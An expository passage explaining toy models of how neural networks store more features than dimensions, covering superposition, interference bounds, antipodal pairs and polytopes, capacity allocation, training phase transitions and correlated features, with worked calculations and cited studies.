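# Toy models of how neural networks store many skills in limited parameters

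## Skills, features and shared dimensions

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Doing this well takes a huge number of separate skills and facts, such as closing a bracket, conjugating a French verb or recalling the capital of Chad. Most of them are rarely needed, but the network has to store them all in a fixed number of parameters. Nobody can yet tell how a large model does this by inspecting it. Researchers therefore build toy models, networks or systems of equations small enough to solve or simulate completely, to work out which skills a network learns, in what order, and how much one skill interferes with another.

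### Parameters, width and loss

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The weights are the network's *parameters*, which change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The lists passed between layers are the *activations*, which differ for every token the network reads. The length of such a list is the layer's *width*, m.

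Width and parameter count are different quantities, though they grow together. A matrix that turns one list of m numbers into another of the same length holds m² weights, and a network has many such matrices. *ArchSpace* (2026), a project for recording research on model architectures, lists a family of models whose width rises fivefold, from 512 to 2,560. As the width rises, the number of layers goes from 8 to 32 and the parameter count grows about fortyfold, from 85 million to 3.36 billion.

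The *loss* measures how badly the network predicts. On a single token it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Training lowers the average. In one *gradient step* the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves all of them a short way downhill:

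θ_new = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Suppose a single number s measures how well the network has learned a skill, and the loss is (1 − s)². At s = 0 the gradient is −2, so with η = 0.1 the first step takes s to 0.2 and the loss from 1 to 0.64. The second step adds only 0.16, taking s to 0.36, because the gradient shrinks as s approaches 1. Practical optimizers such as Adam rescale these steps, as does SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam.

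### Two kinds of direction

A layer's activations and a network's parameters are both lists of numbers, and a list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. Toy models of storage use both spaces, which are easy to confuse.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a layer represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a bridge. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in activation space. If the features have values x_1 to x_n and directions w_1 to w_n, the layer's activation vector is

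h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A feature can be a complicated function of the text, because only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear.

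A *skill*, or task, is the ability to lower the loss on one class of training examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, give each skill a direction t_i in parameter space and define the network's level at that skill as

s_i = (θ − θ_0) · t_i

where θ_0 is the setting of the parameters before training. The level starts at zero and reaches one when the network has mastered the skill. This is a simplifying assumption. The researchers defend it by pointing to task arithmetic, a line of experiments in which adding one set of weight changes to a model adds the corresponding ability.

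A point in activation space is the network's state on one token, while a point in parameter space is a whole network. Features switch on and off as the model reads, whereas skills develop over the course of training. A skill can draw on many features, and several skills can share the same feature. Liu and colleagues use "superposition" for skills whose directions overlap, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes overlap between task vectors. From here on, superposition means, as in the survey, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

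The two spaces also differ greatly in size. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, a width of 5,120 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the model table in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). With one feature per vocabulary token, features would already outnumber the 5,120 dimensions by about thirty to one, before counting anything more abstract. Parameter space would run out of independent directions only if the network had more than 32.8 billion skills. These counts are therefore strong evidence for crowding among features but weak evidence for crowding among skills. A claim that skills collide in parameter space needs a further reason, which in several of the toy models lies in the training updates.

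Even width takes some care to measure in newer designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 carries several parallel streams of activations between its blocks, each as wide as the hidden dimension.

### Sparsity and frequency

A feature or skill is *sparse* if only a small share of examples use it. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is sparse because most text does not mention the bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured sparsity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With each of three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is at most 0.03% of the smallest dictionary.

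That figure is less certain than it looks. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes active features, so some of the sparsity comes from the method. The reconstructions also missed some of the variance in the activations, though they accounted for at least 65% of it. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Still, few researchers doubt that most passages of text lack most of the properties that text can have.

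Rare things are also not equally rare. The usual assumption is a power law: rank the skills from most to least common, and let the frequency of the skill at rank i be

p_i ∝ i^(−α)

The data exponent α sets how steeply skill frequency falls, so a larger α concentrates the data on the common skills. With α = 1 and 1,000 skills, the shares are as follows.

| Rank of skill | Share of examples | On average, one example in |
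|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 7 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 75 |
| 100 | 0.13% | 749 |
| 1,000 | 0.013% | 7,485 |

The ten most common skills make up 39% of the data. The 900 rarest still make up 31%, so a network that ignored them all would perform noticeably worse. With α = 2, the most common skill alone accounts for 61% of the data and the top ten for 94%.

Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law, known as Zipf's law. The evidence that skill frequencies do too is weaker. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, automatically sorted a language model's behavior into discrete skills and found that how often the skills are used roughly follows a power law, though they considered this finding tentative.

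Frequency matters because it weights each skill's loss. If the skills are independent, the total loss is the sum of p_i times the loss on skill i, so the gradient from skill i is also scaled by p_i. At equal levels of mastery, the gradient from the skill at rank 1,000 in the table is a thousand times smaller than the gradient from the skill at rank 1.

For features, p_i is the probability that feature i is active. Several features can be active at once, so these probabilities need not add up to one. Their sum is the expected number of active features.

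### Why crowded directions overlap

Take two directions as vectors of length one. Their *overlap* is their inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they are opposite. Overlap matters as soon as something reads a feature back. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of its direction with the activation vector, which gives

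w_i · h = x_i + (the sum, over every other feature j, of x_j times the overlap of w_i and w_j)

The first term is the value we want. The rest is *interference*, the disturbance from other features active on the same token.

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually orthogonal and so avoid interference. To see why, suppose n unit vectors w_1, …, w_n are mutually orthogonal and some weighted sum of them, c_1 w_1 + … + c_n w_n, equals zero. The inner product of that sum with any w_j is c_j, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a space of m dimensions holds at most m linearly independent vectors. If n exceeds m, at least one pair must overlap, meaning their inner product is not zero.

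How much overlap there must be is the subject of an inequality that Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For n vectors of length one in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the mean squared overlap over all pairs is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that starts by putting all the overlaps into an n-by-n table, with ones on the diagonal. The vectors live in m dimensions, so at most m of the table's eigenvalues are nonzero, and the eigenvalues add up to n, the sum of the diagonal. If m numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m for the squared overlaps. Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the bound.

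For example, three vectors set 120 degrees apart in a plane have a pairwise overlap of −1/2, whose square is 1/4. The formula with n = 3 and m = 2 also gives (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 1/4, so no arrangement has a lower mean squared overlap. If two of the vectors are at a right angle instead, the mean squared overlap is 1/3 wherever the third points in the plane. The bound only limits the average, so a network may still learn this second arrangement if the two orthogonal features are common and the third is very rare.

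When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m and barely depends on n. For Qwen3-32B, with 151,936 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, it is about 0.00019, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.014, or an angle of 89.2 degrees. Increasing the number of features to a million would hardly raise it. The square root of the bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses it in that form.

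Small overlaps between features add up, so a crowded layer can work only if its features are sparse, meaning that most are inactive most of the time. Suppose the overlaps are 0.014 and the active features have strength one and make contributions with random signs. With 300 features active, the interference on any one readout is typically about 0.24, against a signal of 1. With all 151,936 active, it would be about 5.4, much larger than the signal.

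### The scaling law

Much of the interest in these models comes from a regularity in the training of real ones. As networks and datasets grow, the loss falls smoothly, and researchers usually describe the fall by

L = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term L0 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the price of a finite network, and B/D^b the price of finite data. The size exponent a corresponds to α_N in the toy-model literature. If every training step uses fresh text, D grows in proportion to the number of steps, and b then plays the part of the step exponent α_S.

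The standard constants come from the Chinchilla experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports them as L0 = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or about 1.92. Doubling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about a fifth and leaves the others unchanged.

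The decimals in these exponents are not reliable. The replication's own fit to 240 data points barely changes a, to 0.348, but moves b to 0.366. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets nearly the same pair of exponents but finds that generic regression methods, with no scaling formula built in, predict held-out runs better. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits a full set of existing runs well, but its forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs grows. A toy model that gives an exponent of 0.34 has matched a curve fit, which is decent but not strong evidence.

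The formula also combines all skills into one number, the loss. Two networks with the same loss could have learned different things, and the same drop in loss could come from a slight improvement on every skill or from sudden mastery of a few rare ones. Toy models differ on which of these happens.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of shared dimensions is older than large language models. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s, describes each piece of data as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing from the 2000s, showed that if only k of a vector's n entries are nonzero, roughly k log(n/k) suitable measurements are enough to recover it exactly. However, the recovery solves a new optimization problem for every input, which takes far more computation than one layer of a network performs. In 2018 Arora and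 colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, and they used sparse coding to separate the meanings. Several researchers had suspected that trained networks store features in this way before Elhage and colleagues showed it directly in a small network.

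Toy models are useful because they leave out most of the detail of real networks. Liu and colleagues, in their work on skill learning, compare the approach to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from a few quantities and ignores the path of every molecule. Liu, Liu and Gore drop the transformer layers and keep just two facts about language models, that they have more features than dimensions and that features differ in frequency. Because the experimenter creates the data, the true features and frequencies are known exactly, which is never the case for real text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that synthetic tasks can reproduce the smooth fall in loss that large models show, and so can help to identify what a larger network learns and a smaller one misses. Results from a toy model may still not carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues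 wrote of their own findings that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and each model's results have to be checked separately.

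## Storing more features than dimensions

The network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition has a single matrix of weights and never sees any text. Its input is a list x of n feature values that the experimenters draw at random. Each value is active with probability p, independently of the others, and is otherwise zero. An active value is uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

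h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w_i. To rebuild feature i, the network adds a bias b_i to the readout w_i · h and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimizes the importance-weighted squared error:

L = average over inputs of Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The experimenters choose the importance I_i, which stands for how much a mistake on feature i would matter in a real task. The network can always give m features a dimension each and ignore the other n − m. Superposition appears only if some other arrangement has a lower loss.

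### Why a linear network ignores the extra features

Without the ReLU, no other arrangement does. Output i is then x_i|w_i|² plus whatever leaks in from the other features. The biases can cancel the average error, so only the variance v of a feature matters, and the loss becomes

L = v × Σ_i I_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the network represents feature i more fully, while the second measures interference. The probability p affects only v, which multiplies the whole expression, so making the features sparser cannot change which W is best.

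Perfect recovery would require WᵀW to be the identity matrix, which has rank n, but WᵀW has rank at most m. The loss is lowest when WᵀW has ones on the diagonal for the m most important features and zeros everywhere else. The remaining loss is v times the total importance of the other features. Principal component analysis, the standard way to compress data linearly, gives much the same solution.

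If all features are equally important, dropping some of them gives the same loss as storing them all in superposition. With three features in two dimensions, dropping one gives a loss of v. If the network instead places all three 120 degrees apart with |w_i|² = 2/3, each feature is reconstructed at two thirds of its value and adds −1/3 of its value to each of the other two outputs. The loss is then v × (3 × 1/9 + 6 × 1/9) = v. On the forum LessWrong, a researcher posting as Linda and a co-author found the same tie for a triangle and a tetrahedron, with one feature active at a time. When they trained small linear networks on squared error, the arrangement varied from run to run, and two features often ended up almost on top of each other. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the features spread out consistently. So squared error with a linear readout does not favor superposition,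 and a slight difference in importance breaks the tie in favor of dropping features.

### Two features on one line

The smallest case in which the ReLU helps has two equally important features and one dimension. Feature 1 is at +1, feature 2 is at −1, and both biases are zero. Then h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Active features | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
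| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | x_1 | x_1 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | −x_2 | 0 and x_2 | 0 |
| Both | x_1 − x_2 | The difference for the larger, 0 for the smaller | 2 × (smaller value)² |

In the last row, both outputs are too low by exactly the smaller of the two values, which is why its square counts twice. The smaller of two independent uniform values exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t) and its mean square is

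∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², so the expected error is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3. If the network instead drops feature 2 and always outputs zero for it, the mean squared error is ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 when that feature is active, or p/3 overall. With p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.00083 if the features share the line and 0.0167 if the network drops one, which is twenty times as large.

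The gain comes from the ReLU. Without it, feature 1 on its own would produce the outputs x_1 and −x_1, and the second would be an error. The ReLU sets that negative output to zero, so errors occur only when both features are active at once. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which features are either on or off. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are, while the share explained by the ReLU readout approaches 100% as p approaches zero.

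The figure of p/3 slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature, because a positive bias would let the network output the feature's mean, p/2, instead of zero. The error then falls to p/3 − p²/4, which is 0.0160 at p = 0.05. This hardly matters for rare features, but it reverses the result for common ones, since the pair has the lower error only if p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

### When sharing pays

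Elhage and colleagues mapped what this two-feature network learns as they varied the probability p from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of feature 2 from a tenth to ten times that of feature 1. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The phase diagram has three regions. In one the network stores only feature 1, in another it stores only feature 2, and in the third it stores both in opposite directions along its one dimension, as an *antipodal pair*.

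The zero-bias calculation approximates the boundaries. If feature 2 has importance I, storing the pair gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping feature 2 gives a loss of Ip/3, so storing the pair is better when I is greater than p/(2 − p). Similarly, storing the pair is better than dropping feature 1 when I is less than (2 − p)/p. At p = 0.5, the network should store both features on the same line if I is between 1/3 and 3. At p = 0.05, the range widens to between 1/39 and 39, so a rare feature can be worth storing even if it is far less important than its partner.

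At each boundary the losses of two arrangements cross, and the best arrangement changes abruptly from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions. But their theoretical map compares only a few candidate arrangements. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly between arrangements, so not every boundary is sharp. He also found an arrangement missing from the original list, which occurs when both features are common and important. The network gives both features a weight of about 1/√2, so it stores their sum and returns the average for each.

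### Polygons and polyhedra

In higher dimensions, the same trade-off produces more complex arrangements. Three features fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only feature 1 is active, the readouts for the other two are −x_1/2, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers x_1 exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features. Such inputs are very rare if the features are sparse.

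Less important features are the first to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles to each other, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, it began to store the less important ones in antipodal pairs, then in other geometric arrangements. Eventually the most important features shared dimensions too.

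To study the shapes more closely, "Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 400 features, all alike, and 30 dimensions. It measured the average number of *dimensions per feature* as m divided by the sum of all the |w_i|², since |w_i|² is close to 1 for features the network represents and close to 0 for those it ignores. As the features became sparser, this average fell unevenly, staying at 1/2 over a wide range where the network used antipodal pairs. The values for individual features also clustered at several other numbers, each of which matches a regular shape.

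| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network contains many of these groups, at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with others in its own group. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find the arrangement of electrons on a sphere that minimizes their energy. With five electrons, three form a triangle around the equator and one sits at each pole. When five features take this shape in the toy network, the three in the triangle get 2/3 of a dimension each and the two at the poles get 1/2 each, rather than an equal 3/5, because the triangle and the pair occupy separate subspaces.

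Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they have a positive overlap of 0.31, and the ReLU lets the resulting interference through. The network learns a small negative bias that reduces this interference, and it lengthens its vectors to make up for the signal the bias removes.

If one feature in a pentagon becomes more common than the rest, the other four move away from it. If it becomes rarer, they move toward it, until at some point the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Correlated inputs distort the shapes in other ways.

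Several outside groups, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, reproduced parts of these results with their own code, so the shapes are not a programming error. But the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" to Elhage and colleagues, who suspected it was at least partly a quirk of this network. Two of them later found that the shapes are cleaner when more features compete for space and training lasts longer.

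### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, offer a more general account of which features share. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. Shi and colleagues note that this is algebraically the same as the dimensions-per-feature measure that Elhage and colleagues applied to single features. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, the squared overlaps are 1 for the feature with itself, 0.095 for each neighbor and 0.655 for each of the two far corners, which add up to 2.5 and give a capacity of 2/5. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so the width of the layer acts as a budget.

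Suppose that extra capacity never makes the loss worse. At the minimum of the loss, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions cannot lower the loss, so the benefit of a little more capacity, −∂L/∂C_i, must have the same value λ for all of them. A feature gets a whole dimension if its benefit is still at least λ when C_i reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its benefit is at most λ even at C_i = 0. Sharing requires diminishing returns, because if each increase in capacity lowered the loss more than the last, the best allocation would give each feature either a whole dimension or none.

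To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues turned to a different toy model, in which the network has to output the single number y = Σ_i v_i x_i² and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The coefficient v_i plays the part of importance. The features have mean zero and variance one, and their sparsity enters through the kurtosis k, the average of x_i⁴. The expected loss is

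(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

As the kurtosis k grows, getting each feature's own contribution right matters more and interference matters less. In the best allocation, the network ignores features with v_i below 2λ/(k − 1), gives each feature with v_i above λ its own dimension, and has the rest share dimensions. Sharing occurs only when k is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution.

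If each feature is zero except with probability p, when it takes one of two opposite values, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing requires p to be below 1/3. With p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 20. At that kurtosis, in a network with six features and three neurons where five of the features have a coefficient of 1, the sixth gets no capacity if its coefficient is below about 0.16 and a full dimension once it reaches about 2.16. The other five then have a capacity of 0.4 each, which uses up the remaining two dimensions.

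These thresholds come from the quadratic model, whose network computes something new instead of reconstructing its input. The ReLU network shows the same qualitative pattern, in which important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones get none, and sparsity widens the range in between, where features share dimensions. But the shared features in the quadratic model form one large, loosely organized group instead of the pairs and pentagons found in the ReLU network. The rule about marginal benefit is therefore much more likely to carry over to other networks than any particular shape.

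### Jumps during training

A toy network reaches its final arrangement of features through sudden jumps during training. Elhage and colleagues followed a network in which every feature ended up in an antipodal pair, and saw individual features jump between different fractions of a dimension and swap places. The loss dropped suddenly at these jumps, slightly at the first and more at the second. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many such jumps, but did not test this on a large model.

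*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied the stages of training in a case small enough for exact formulas, with two dimensions, six features, and exactly one feature active on each input. Here, regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. A network near one of them changes slowly, which produces a plateau in the loss curve.

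Their formula gives the loss at each stage. Ignoring one of the six features adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the loss. A square stores four features without interference when only one is active, and ignores the other two, so its loss is 0.111. A pentagon has a loss of 0.069, which is 0.056 for the feature it ignores plus 0.013 for the positive overlap between neighbors. The network can reduce this to 0.062 by always outputting the missing feature's average value. A hexagon stores all six features, and its loss of 0.048 comes entirely from interference.

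The better arrangements are also more complex, as measured by the *local learning coefficient*, which reflects how tightly an arrangement constrains the parameters. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss. The coefficient is 1.5 higher for the hexagon (8.5) than for the pentagon (7) because the hexagon fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free: the two coordinates of the sixth direction and its bias. When Chen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, the estimated coefficient rose whenever the loss dropped, and they describe the two curves as "opposing staircases."

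They explain this with Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability in light of the data. The arrangement that receives most of the probability is, roughly, the one with the smallest value of

(number of examples) × (loss) + (learning coefficient) × log(number of examples)

With few examples, the second term can outweigh the first and favor the simpler arrangement. The first term grows faster as examples are added, so the arrangement with lower loss is eventually favored. Experiments in the toy model confirmed the main transition that this formula predicts. However, the formula does not describe gradient descent, so it does not predict how long a network will stay at a pentagon during training. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that each jump in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, but the matching staircases are evidence for this only in very small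 networks.

### Interference weights

Overlap between features also affects attempts to work out how a network computes. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the same network as a small circuit meant to copy each feature to its own output. The circuit's effective weights are the entries of WᵀW, which would ideally be ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, many of the off-diagonal entries cannot be zero. These nonzero entries are called *interference weights*, and they affect the output but serve no purpose.

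The researchers trained two copies of a network with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02 from different random starting points, then compared them weight by weight. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated because the features were arranged differently in each. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, reported a similar pattern in how strongly the same feature promoted each possible next token in two trained models. The similarity is indirect evidence that interference weights exist in real networks.

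Deleting small weights can fail to separate interference from useful weights, because the two can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues showed this with a harder model, in which the features affect one another through a random matrix and the network squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions. A more reliable test is to remove a weight and measure the change in loss, but with ten million features there would be 10¹⁴ weights to test. The researchers described their note as preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in all of it.

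Interference also makes a network easier to attack, since small changes to many unrelated inputs can add up to a large error on one important feature. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

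### Do real networks store features this way?

Critics often object that the model may describe real networks only in the broadest terms. Few observations support the particular arrangements of features, and Elhage and colleagues were more confident that superposition would generalize than that these arrangements or the training jumps would. Some later findings also fit the model poorly. *Towards Monosemanticity* found that a larger dictionary often split one feature into several closely related ones, whereas the basic toy model starts from a fixed list of independent features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, rather than using one direction per feature.

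Neurons that respond to several unrelated features first prompted the idea of superposition, but they can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons appear in layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random initialization happens to assign several features to one neuron, and training leaves them there.

The toy model also assumes a particular loss function. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU and penalized errors on only one target feature per input. The target was uniform between 0 and 1, and each of the 99 other features, which served as background, was present with probability 0.95 at a strength of at most 0.1. With two dimensions, the network learned a direction for each of the 100 features. When they switched on one feature at a time, the correct output was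 the highest for 31 of them. In the setting without background features, getting more than 50 right was fairly easy. They concluded that superposition needs a nonlinearity only under certain assumptions about the loss.

Readers of the post replied that this loss makes the task much too easy. One of them had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and found that ignoring inactive features made the problem unrealistic. A simple calculation supports them. If 100 unit vectors are spaced evenly around a circle and one feature is active, that feature's readout is perfect, so the loss is zero. But its nearest neighbors are 3.6 degrees away, and their readouts are 99.8% as large. Dozens of features would appear active at once to anything that used these readouts.

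Roe acknowledged that the experiment depends on selecting the target feature, but thought that real networks might have their own ways of coping with heavy interference. The post compares this selection to cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct token. The comparison is only partly right, because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one. A high score for a wrong token therefore lowers the probability of the correct one, so interference in the final layer still increases a language model's loss. The increase is smaller than it would be under squared error, because a wrong token adds almost nothing to the loss as long as its score stays well below the correct token's.

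## Features and skills that occur together

In most of the toy networks described so far, each feature turns on or off independently of the others, but in real text some features often occur together and others rarely do. A passage that mentions Christmas is far more likely than average to mention December, while a word is rarely both French and Finnish. These patterns determine how often features that share dimensions interfere with each other, and this interference is sometimes useful.

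### Opposite directions or one shared direction

For the two features stored in opposite directions on one line, the expected error depends on q, the probability that both are active on the same input. With their values still independent, the squared error averages 1/3 when both are active and is zero otherwise, so the expected error is q/3. If the features activate independently, q = p², which gives the earlier result of p²/3. If they never occur together, q and the error are both zero. If they always occur together, q equals p and the error is p/3, the same as dropping one feature and outputting zero for it.

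Features that often occur together can share a single direction. If both have a weight of 1/√2, the layer stores (x_1 + x_2)/√2, and the network returns the average of the two values for each feature. The squared error is (x_1 − x_2)²/2, which averages p/3 − q/4. The table below compares the arrangements at p = 0.05. Its last column assumes that the network outputs the mean of the feature it drops.

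| Probability that both are active (q) | Opposite directions | One shared direction | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0 | 0.0167 | 0.0160 |
| 0.0025 (independent) | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.0117 | 0.0160 |
| 0.04 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 | 0.0160 |
| 0.05 (always together) | 0.0167 | 0.0042 | 0.0160 |

The opposed pair has a lower error than the merged pair as long as q is below 4p/7. Merging therefore gives the lower error only when each feature appears in more than about 57% of the cases where the other does.

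The best way to store two features also depends on their values. If the features are always active together with equal values, x_1 − x_2 is always zero, and one shared direction stores both without error. Opposite directions would then be the worst choice, because the features would cancel and the network would output zero for both, with an error of 2p/3.

### Bundles of features

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of feature set. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes the features either all active or all zero, but each active feature gets its own value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

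With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the networks placed correlated features at right angles, where they do not interfere, and anticorrelated features in opposite directions, where they can share a dimension without loss of accuracy. Three correlated pairs do not fit in a plane at right angles to one another, so the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Neighbors in a hexagon have an overlap of 1/2, so each member of an active pair raises the other's readout.

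Correlated features also tended to be at right angles in a larger network, which represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so the overlap was between the sets. If real networks do the same, researchers could study one narrow kind of text as though its features were not in superposition.

When space is short, a network can also merge correlated features. It then keeps only their *principal component*, the combination that varies most, and discards the difference between them. For two similar features a and b, the principal component is (a + b)/√2. In the experiment with three correlated pairs in a plane, the number of pairs that merged depended on how often each pair was active. No pair merged when the probability of a pair being active was below about 0.05. One pair merged between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15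 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution was close to ordinary principal component analysis.

Sparsity probably matters here because the two arrangements cause errors on different inputs. Merging two features loses the difference between them whenever their pair is active. Giving them separate directions preserves much of this difference but crowds the plane, which does the most harm when several pairs are active at once. This happens more often as p rises.

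A network can also merge features during just one stage of training. Elhage and colleagues tracked a network as it learned to represent two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions. It first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis, then moved to a better nonlinear one. The features often ended up arranged as an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

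Whether merging counts as a failure depends on what the researcher is looking for. Shi and colleagues note that a method designed to find a separate direction for each property may treat merging as a failure, even if it was the best use of the space. Merging also doesn't prove that features are correlated, since the averaging solution that McGrath found arises with independent features.

Correlations between features also make their arrangement more predictable. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks under each of several correlation patterns and compared the angles between their class directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.80 for inputs with a global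 pattern of correlation. Two networks trained on the same text may therefore overlap the same features, which we would not expect if they packed features at random.

### Overlap that helps

The correlated sets in these experiments were artificial. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) instead took their correlations from Wikipedia. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and treated each as a feature equal to 1 if the word appears in a passage and 0 if not. Each passage joined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, which gave about 1.6 million training samples. They used the same ReLU autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues.

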